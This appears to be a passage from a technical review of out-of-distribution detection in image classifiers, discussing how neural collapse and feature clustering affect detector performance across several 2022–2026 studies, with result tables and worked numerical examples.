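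So far, collapse measures have selected detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists had about the same regret as the predicted ones. Even on the ResNet-18s, random shortlists did no worse when the choice was limited to scores computed from the outputs. The method also standardises the collapse measures within each architecture, so applying it to a new architecture requires several networks of that type.

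### Experiments that make clusters tighter

A correlation can't show whether tighter clusters cause better detection, so some researchers have changed the clustering during training. This requires retraining the classifier, but it tests an assumption that many post-hoc scores depend on.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes networks with one loosely clustered layer and one tightly clustered layer. The main network, or encoder, is trained with an extra loss that pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. A two-layer projector follows the encoder. Its weights are fixed in the evenly spread arrangement of neural collapse, and it scales its output to a fixed length.

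They trained these networks on ImageNet-100 and computed the energy score at both layers, using eight OOD datasets. To measure transfer, they trained a small classifier on each layer's features to recognise the classes in the OOD datasets. In the table, lower is better for both error rates, and a lower spread ratio means tighter clusters.

| Network and layer | Spread ratio | FPR95 | Transfer error |
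|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |

On all three networks, the more tightly clustered layer was better for detection and worse for transfer. This trade-off is plausible because features that contain little information beyond the class have limited use in learning new classes. Across the layers of a VGG17, detection improved with collapse (correlation 0.77) while transfer got worse (−0.60).

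But the projector also comes later in the network than the encoder and classifies ID images more accurately, so collapse isn't the only difference between them. A fairer test compared two VGG17s with the same layers, one with a fixed projector and one with a trainable one. Fixing the projector lowered the spread ratio from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10%. It also lowered classification error from 15.10% to 12.62%, which may explain some of the drop in FPR95.

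Other results from Harun and colleagues don't follow the pattern. A single-layer projector had a spread ratio of 0.375, slightly tighter than the two-layer version, but its FPR95 was 87.37%. A wider projector had the tightest clusters, with a spread ratio of 0.320, and an FPR95 of 69.73%. On ViT-Tiny, FPR95 improved from 90.17% with an ordinary network to 83.16% with the full method, even though the spread ratio rose from 2.467 to 2.748.

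The ordinary networks were also weak baselines. Energy had an FPR95 of 94.92% on VGG17 and 97.40% on ResNet18, while random guessing gives 95%. All the networks were trained with label smoothing, which discourages large gaps between the correct logit and the others. The large gains may partly reflect how poorly energy works with label smoothing.

### Feature normalisation and early collapse

In *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Haas, Yolland and Rabus tightened clusters with a simpler change. During training, they divided each feature vector by its length before the last layer, so the network could separate classes only by direction. They scored each input by the density of its feature vector under a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class.

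They trained 15 networks with different random seeds for each version. The table gives average AUROCs and accuracy for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 60 epochs | 91.2 | 82.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| Ordinary, 350 epochs | 91.5 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
| Normalised, 60 epochs | 93.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 92.7 |

After 60 epochs, normalisation had lowered the spread ratio from 2.690 to 0.171. Detection was better than after 350 ordinary epochs even though accuracy was slightly lower, so higher accuracy can't fully explain the improvement. The worst of the 15 networks improved most, with its AUROC on SVHN rising from 84.8% to 92.4% at 60 epochs. On a ResNet-50, however, 350 ordinary epochs gave a higher average on SVHN (95.5%) than 100 normalised ones (94.5%).

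The evidence that collapse caused the improvement is weaker. Over 350 epochs of training, the unevenness of the angles between class means correlated with AUROC at −0.894. But almost everything about a network changes early in training, including its accuracy. Between epochs 150 and 350, when the networks had mostly finished learning, there was no correlation. The 2022 paper doesn't present collapse as the only mechanism.

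The same three researchers later gave a different explanation in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023) and described the earlier link to collapse as unclear. They again normalised features during training, but scored each image by the length of its features before normalisation. Ordinary training pushes all features towards equal lengths as the network approaches collapse, which removes information about individual images. If a layer normalises the features, their lengths before that layer are free to vary.

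Haas and colleagues also explain why familiar images should get longer features. After normalisation, a feature's length doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient with respect to the feature is at right angles to it. Moving a feature of length 3 by one unit at right angles increases its length to √10, or about 3.16. If training could move features directly, each step would lengthen them, and those that moved most would grow most. Training actually changes weights that all images share. Haas and colleagues argue that these changes mainly serve features common to many images, so length indicates how familiar an image is.

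With this score, a ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs reached an AUROC of 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. According to the paper, the method doesn't require neural collapse. Normalisation changes both how tightly feature directions cluster and how much feature lengths vary, so its benefits alone aren't evidence for tight clusters.

### Centre loss and the conflicting results

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that tighter clusters can make detection worse. He trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with centre loss to tighten its clusters. Centre loss raised accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%.

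This is weak evidence that centre loss harms detection. The comparison used one random seed, and the difference of 1.17 points is not much larger than the standard deviation over five seeds, which was 0.85 points of AUROC for the version with centre loss. The detector is also more than a plain post-hoc score, because it feeds the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax output into a small network trained on examples of SVHN and random noise. Two of the three OOD test sets contain more images of these kinds. On the third, a selection of CIFAR-100 classes, centre loss lowered AUROC from 90.79% to 89.55%.

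Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance uses, or make inputs that fall between classes harder to detect. Neither follows from tightness alone. If all the ID clusters shrink by half and the OOD features stay where they are, an OOD feature's Mahalanobis distance from a class mean doubles. Detection gets worse only if OOD features also move closer to the class means, or if the clusters shrink in a way that the shared covariance fits poorly.

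The choice of score explains some of the disagreement between these studies. In the DML experiments described earlier, centre loss made feature length more useful and cosine less useful on the same network. Harun and colleagues used energy, Haas and colleagues used a Gaussian density and later length, and Ray used a trained combination, so there's no reason to expect the same effect in all of them.

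The two studies also used different layers. Harun and colleagues compared an encoder with the projector after it, while Ray combined features from the middle and end of the network. In Ray's version with centre loss, using only features from the end of the network lowered average AUROC from 93.66% to 92.70%. Earlier layers may keep texture information that the final features have lost.

It is less clear whether detection worsens beyond some strength of collapse. The results from different projectors show that the tightest clusters aren't always best, and Haas and colleagues found no further relationship between collapse and detection late in training, but neither result identifies an ideal level. The spread ratio also isn't comparable across papers. It was below 3 in Haas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and in the thousands in Zhang and Xiang's CIFAR-100 networks. Researchers would need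 to vary the strength of clustering in one architecture and test several scores at several layers to separate these explanations.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* finds that LogitNorm, which normalises logits during training, can also cause harmful feature collapse. Adding a term to the loss that accounts for distances between features improved many post-hoc detectors.

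### When every class comes from the same domain

Tight clusters can also be harmful when all the training images have the same visual style. A classifier of satellite images has to tell forests from rivers, but recognising that an image was taken from above doesn't help it predict the class, because every training image has that property. Weight decay penalises the weights needed to represent this property, and training tends to suppress it. An X-ray may then produce features similar to those of a satellite image.

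Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call this domain-sensitivity collapse. They studied eight datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and clothing. They measured how many directions the features use by calculating the effective rank, which is 5 if the variance is spread equally over five directions and lower if one of them dominates. On six datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, so the features contained little besides class information. It was about 62 times the number of classes on photographs of rocks and 13 times on photographs of household waste, which both vary more within each class.

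They trained ResNet-50s initialized with ImageNet weights and tested them on OOD images from a different domain, such as digits or chest X-rays, and on images from classes withheld from the same dataset. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight datasets. The "guided" columns give results for networks trained with the method Yang and colleagues propose.

| Score | Other domains | Other domains, guided | Withheld classes | Withheld classes, guided |
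|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.99 | 84.32 | 73.02 | 76.62 |
| Energy | 81.74 | 85.43 | 72.88 | 76.98 |
| NCI | 83.67 | 89.95 | 70.44 | 74.84 |
| KNN | 87.44 | 92.41 | 72.18 | 72.93 |
| ViM | 90.81 | 95.32 | 73.70 | 78.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.21 | 95.57 | 72.35 | 77.57 |

Images from other domains should be very easy to reject. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 99.63% on them with features from DINOv2, a large model trained without labels on varied images. But on withheld classes, DINOv2 features gave only 62.31%, well below those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Training on the classes had made the ResNet-50 better at telling related classes apart and worse at recognising images from other domains.

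The guided method is meant to combine both strengths. The network is also trained to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the classes. DINOv2 isn't needed after training, so any post-hoc detector can use the resulting network without extra computation. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 tests, which supports the explanation. However, DINOv2 also supplies knowledge from its own training data, so the wider spread of features may not account for the whole improvement.

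Yang and colleagues prove that distance and logit scores become insensitive to OOD images when ID and OOD features look alike in the directions that separate the classes and both have little content in the other directions. In 28 of 30 tests on the ordinary networks for the six collapsed datasets, however, OOD features had more content than ID features outside the class directions. The information there was weaker but not gone, which may be why the Mahalanobis distance and ViM did much better than MSP and energy.

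These results can be reconciled with those of Harun and colleagues. ImageNet-100 contains animals, vehicles and household objects, so differences in visual style can help separate its classes. A network trained on it can form tight clusters and still respond to an unusual style. When a network is trained on tissue samples, the same pressure to favour class information removes the information a detector needs to recognise a photograph of a street as out-of-distribution.

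### Recovering information from weak directions

A post-hoc detector may be able to recover any information that remains in the weak directions. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose D-KNN for this purpose in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*. It splits each feature into a part along the main directions of the training data and a residual. It then computes a nearest-neighbour distance for each part and standardises it using that distance's mean and standard deviation on ID data. The score is a weighted sum of the two standardised distances.

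Suppose ID distances in the main directions average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and residual distances average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An OOD image has a main distance of 10 and a residual distance of 0.3. Its combined distance is almost the same as a typical ID image's, because the residual contributes so little. After standardisation, its main distance is 0 and its residual distance is 10, so the image stands out.

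On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 on handwritten digits from 31.3% for KNN to 2.3%. The plain energy score already had an FPR95 of 0.01% on these digits, so the logits also contained the information needed to detect them. Average FPR95 over seven OOD sets fell from 36.8% to 26.7%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and FPR95 on ImageNet-O rose from 64.9% to 74.5%.

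Emphasising the residual isn't always the right choice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did the opposite and removed weak directions from the features before scoring. On VGG-13, this improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons. Weak directions can contain evidence that an image is out-of-distribution, but they can also contain variation unrelated to that.

### Higher class scores without a better ranking

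A detector could also try to tighten the clusters at test time by moving each feature towards the nearest class before scoring it. An ID feature should move easily into its own class's region and receive a higher score. *Attraction–Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) shows that this may not help, because OOD features move towards the classes too and AUROC depends only on the order of ID and OOD scores.

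Consider three ID images and two OOD images:

| Image | Score before | Score after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID image A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| ID image B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| ID image C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| OOD image X | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| OOD image Y | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Every score rises, and the average increase is slightly larger for ID images (0.13) than for OOD images (0.12). Before the change, the ID image scores higher in five of the six ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Afterwards, C scores above X, but Y now scores above both B and C. This leaves four of the six pairs in the right order, and AUROC falls to 67%. The large increase for A doesn't affect AUROC because A already scored above both OOD images.

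If there are no ties, the change in AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs whose order the refinement corrects minus the share whose order it spoils. A refinement that preserves the order of all scores therefore can't change AUROC. One that reverses the order of any two inputs will lower AUROC for some choice of ID and OOD distributions, so it can't guarantee an improvement on every task.

Wang and Xiao tested this with a detector that moves each test feature across the surface of a sphere toward stored training features. Its score is the highest similarity to any class at any point on the path, so it can never fall below its starting value. In one version, the feature moves only toward the class it is currently most similar to. On held-out ImageNet-1K images, five steps of this version raised AUROC from 71.79% to 72.93%. With the same settings, AUROC fell from 89.42% to 87.98% on CIFAR-10, from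 84.26% to 83.84% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.09% to 87.53% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset.

The feature's most similar class stayed the same along all 20,205 paths checked, so the losses didn't come from features drifting into the wrong class. Another version, in which several classes attract the feature at once, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lowered it to 65.99% on ImageNet-1K.

Small changes affect AUROC mainly through pairs of ID and OOD images that start with almost equal scores. Wang and Xiao tested this with a separate, very small movement away from the class centres. They checked whether the movement favoured the ID image on average among the 5% of pairs with the closest starting scores. The result matched the direction of the AUROC change in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs indicated the wrong direction on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. A user can apply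 the same check to a new refinement, but needs OOD examples similar to those the detector will encounter.
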